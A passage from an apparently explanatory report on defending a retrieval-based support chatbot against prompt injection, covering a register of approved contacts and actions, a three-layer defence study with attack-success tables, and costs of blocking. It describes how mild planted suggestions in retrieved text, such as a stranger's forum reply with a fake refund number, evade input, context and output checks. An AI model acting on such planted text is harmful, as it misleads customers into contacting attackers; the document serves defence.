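#### Harmful advice without a contact

If the assistant repeats the forum advice to turn off the firewall, its answer contains no number, link or product for the check to compare.

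The rule that safety questions use only staff text helps if the software recognises that a question is about safety. Staff could also register sensitive actions, such as turning off the firewall, resetting a password or opening the case. When a draft mentions one, the software would require a staff article that recommends the action for the same problem. The software can easily find the word "firewall", but a draft might describe the setting without naming it, and a second model that looks for such descriptions will make mistakes. The register therefore gives much weaker protection for actions than for phone numbers.

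### An output check alongside other defences

Restricted recommendations are one kind of output check, and Ahmed and colleagues measured what an output check adds to other defences. Their framework for retrieval chatbots has three layers:

- *The input layer* screens the user's message for typical attack phrases and unusual meaning.
- *The context layer* tags the company's rules, the retrieved text and the user's message, and tells the model which has priority. It also scans retrieved chunks for attack phrases.
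- *The output layer* blocks answers that reveal the system prompt, contain signs of a hijacked model or include harmful content. It sends answers that drift from the chatbot's usual manner to a person.

The researchers built a customer-support chatbot with 500 documents from public product manuals and FAQs, and ran it on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Of the 5,080 samples in their data, they kept 284 attacks and 224 harmless questions for the final test. The table gives averages over the three models.

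| Layers switched on | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless questions blocked or altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| Input | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Context | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Output | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Input and context | 31.5% | 5.8% |
| Input and output | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| Context and output | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

The output layer was the most effective on its own, and adding it to the other two cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 11.3%. NeMo Guardrails, an existing product tested for comparison, let through 35.1% of attacks.

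The paper claims that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual ones, but its own figures contradict this. The three layers separately cut the rate by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 percentage points, which adds up to 79.6, while together they cut it by 60.1. A fairer comparison assumes that each layer stops the same share of attacks whether or not the others are on:

71.4% × (44.2 / 71.4) × (51.8 / 71.4) × (38.6 / 71.4) ≈ 17.3%

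The measured 11.3% is lower than that, so the layers do seem to complement each other, if the measurements are sound.

Some of these figures are open to doubt. For leaks of the system prompt and for harmful content, the researchers judged whether an attack had worked with essentially the same tests the output layer used to block answers, so an answer that passed the layer would almost automatically count as a failed attack. However, the automatic scores did agree well with a human's on 100 samples. The false-alarm figures are also odd. The input layer alone blocked or altered 5.1% of harmless questions, and switching on two more layers shouldn't reduce that to 4.8%. The paper's explanation is that the context layer leaves fewer attacks for the output layer to deal with, but harmless questions contain no attacks. The paper also gives two different totals for the number of attacks in the data,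 2,240 and 2,840.

For a help centre, the mix of attacks matters more. In 184 of the 284 test cases, the attacker typed the attack into the chat, and the other 100 involved a planted document. Planted documents bypass the input layer. Of the 32 attacks the team examined that had got past all three layers, eight were mild suggestions in retrieved text, such as a remark at the end of an FAQ entry, with none of the usual attack phrases.

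Passage C is of that kind. It would probably get past the scan of retrieved chunks, which looks for attempts to override the rules or change the chatbot's role. The resulting answer would probably get past the output layer too, because a polite sentence with a refund number contains nothing harmful and sounds like a support chatbot, and the layer doesn't check phone numbers or links against a list. A register would make that check possible. The framework also treats everything the search returns as reference material and ranks it above the user's message, so on Brindle's help centre a stranger's forum reply would outrank the customer's own message. Separate ranks for staff and customer text would fix this.

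### What the restriction costs

Ahmed and colleagues' false-alarm rate of 4.8% is the closest thing to data on how many answers would be lost. At that rate, a chatbot that gets 10,000 harmless questions a month would block or alter 480 of them. The answers that got through were nearly as good, scoring 0.89 for similarity to a human's answer, compared with 0.91 without any defence. Those figures come from checks that estimate whether a text is suspicious. A register check compares exact values, so its false alarms should come mainly from gaps in the register and from codes that look like phone numbers.

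A short register could still make the assistant noticeably worse. TechNadu warns that Salesforce's rule may disrupt agents that link to outside documentation or display images from other sites. A customer who asks a simple question and gets only a link to the contact page may well phone instead, which costs Brindle more than a good answer from the assistant would have.

The check takes little computing time. The output layer in Ahmed and colleagues' test added about 29 milliseconds to a typical answer, most of it spent comparing meanings, which a check against a register doesn't require. Holding the answer back until the model has finished writing it will usually cause a longer delay than the check.

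Before it blocks anything, Brindle can measure how many good answers the check would stop. It runs the check for a month in log-only mode, as Glean's check allows, and an employee reads the answers it would have stopped. Suppose 240 of 300 such answers contain a harmless link or code. Staff add the common links and codes to the register, run the old answers through the check again, and switch on blocking when it would stop few enough good answers. They can start with phone numbers in refund answers, where the list of approved values is short and a mistake harms the customer most.
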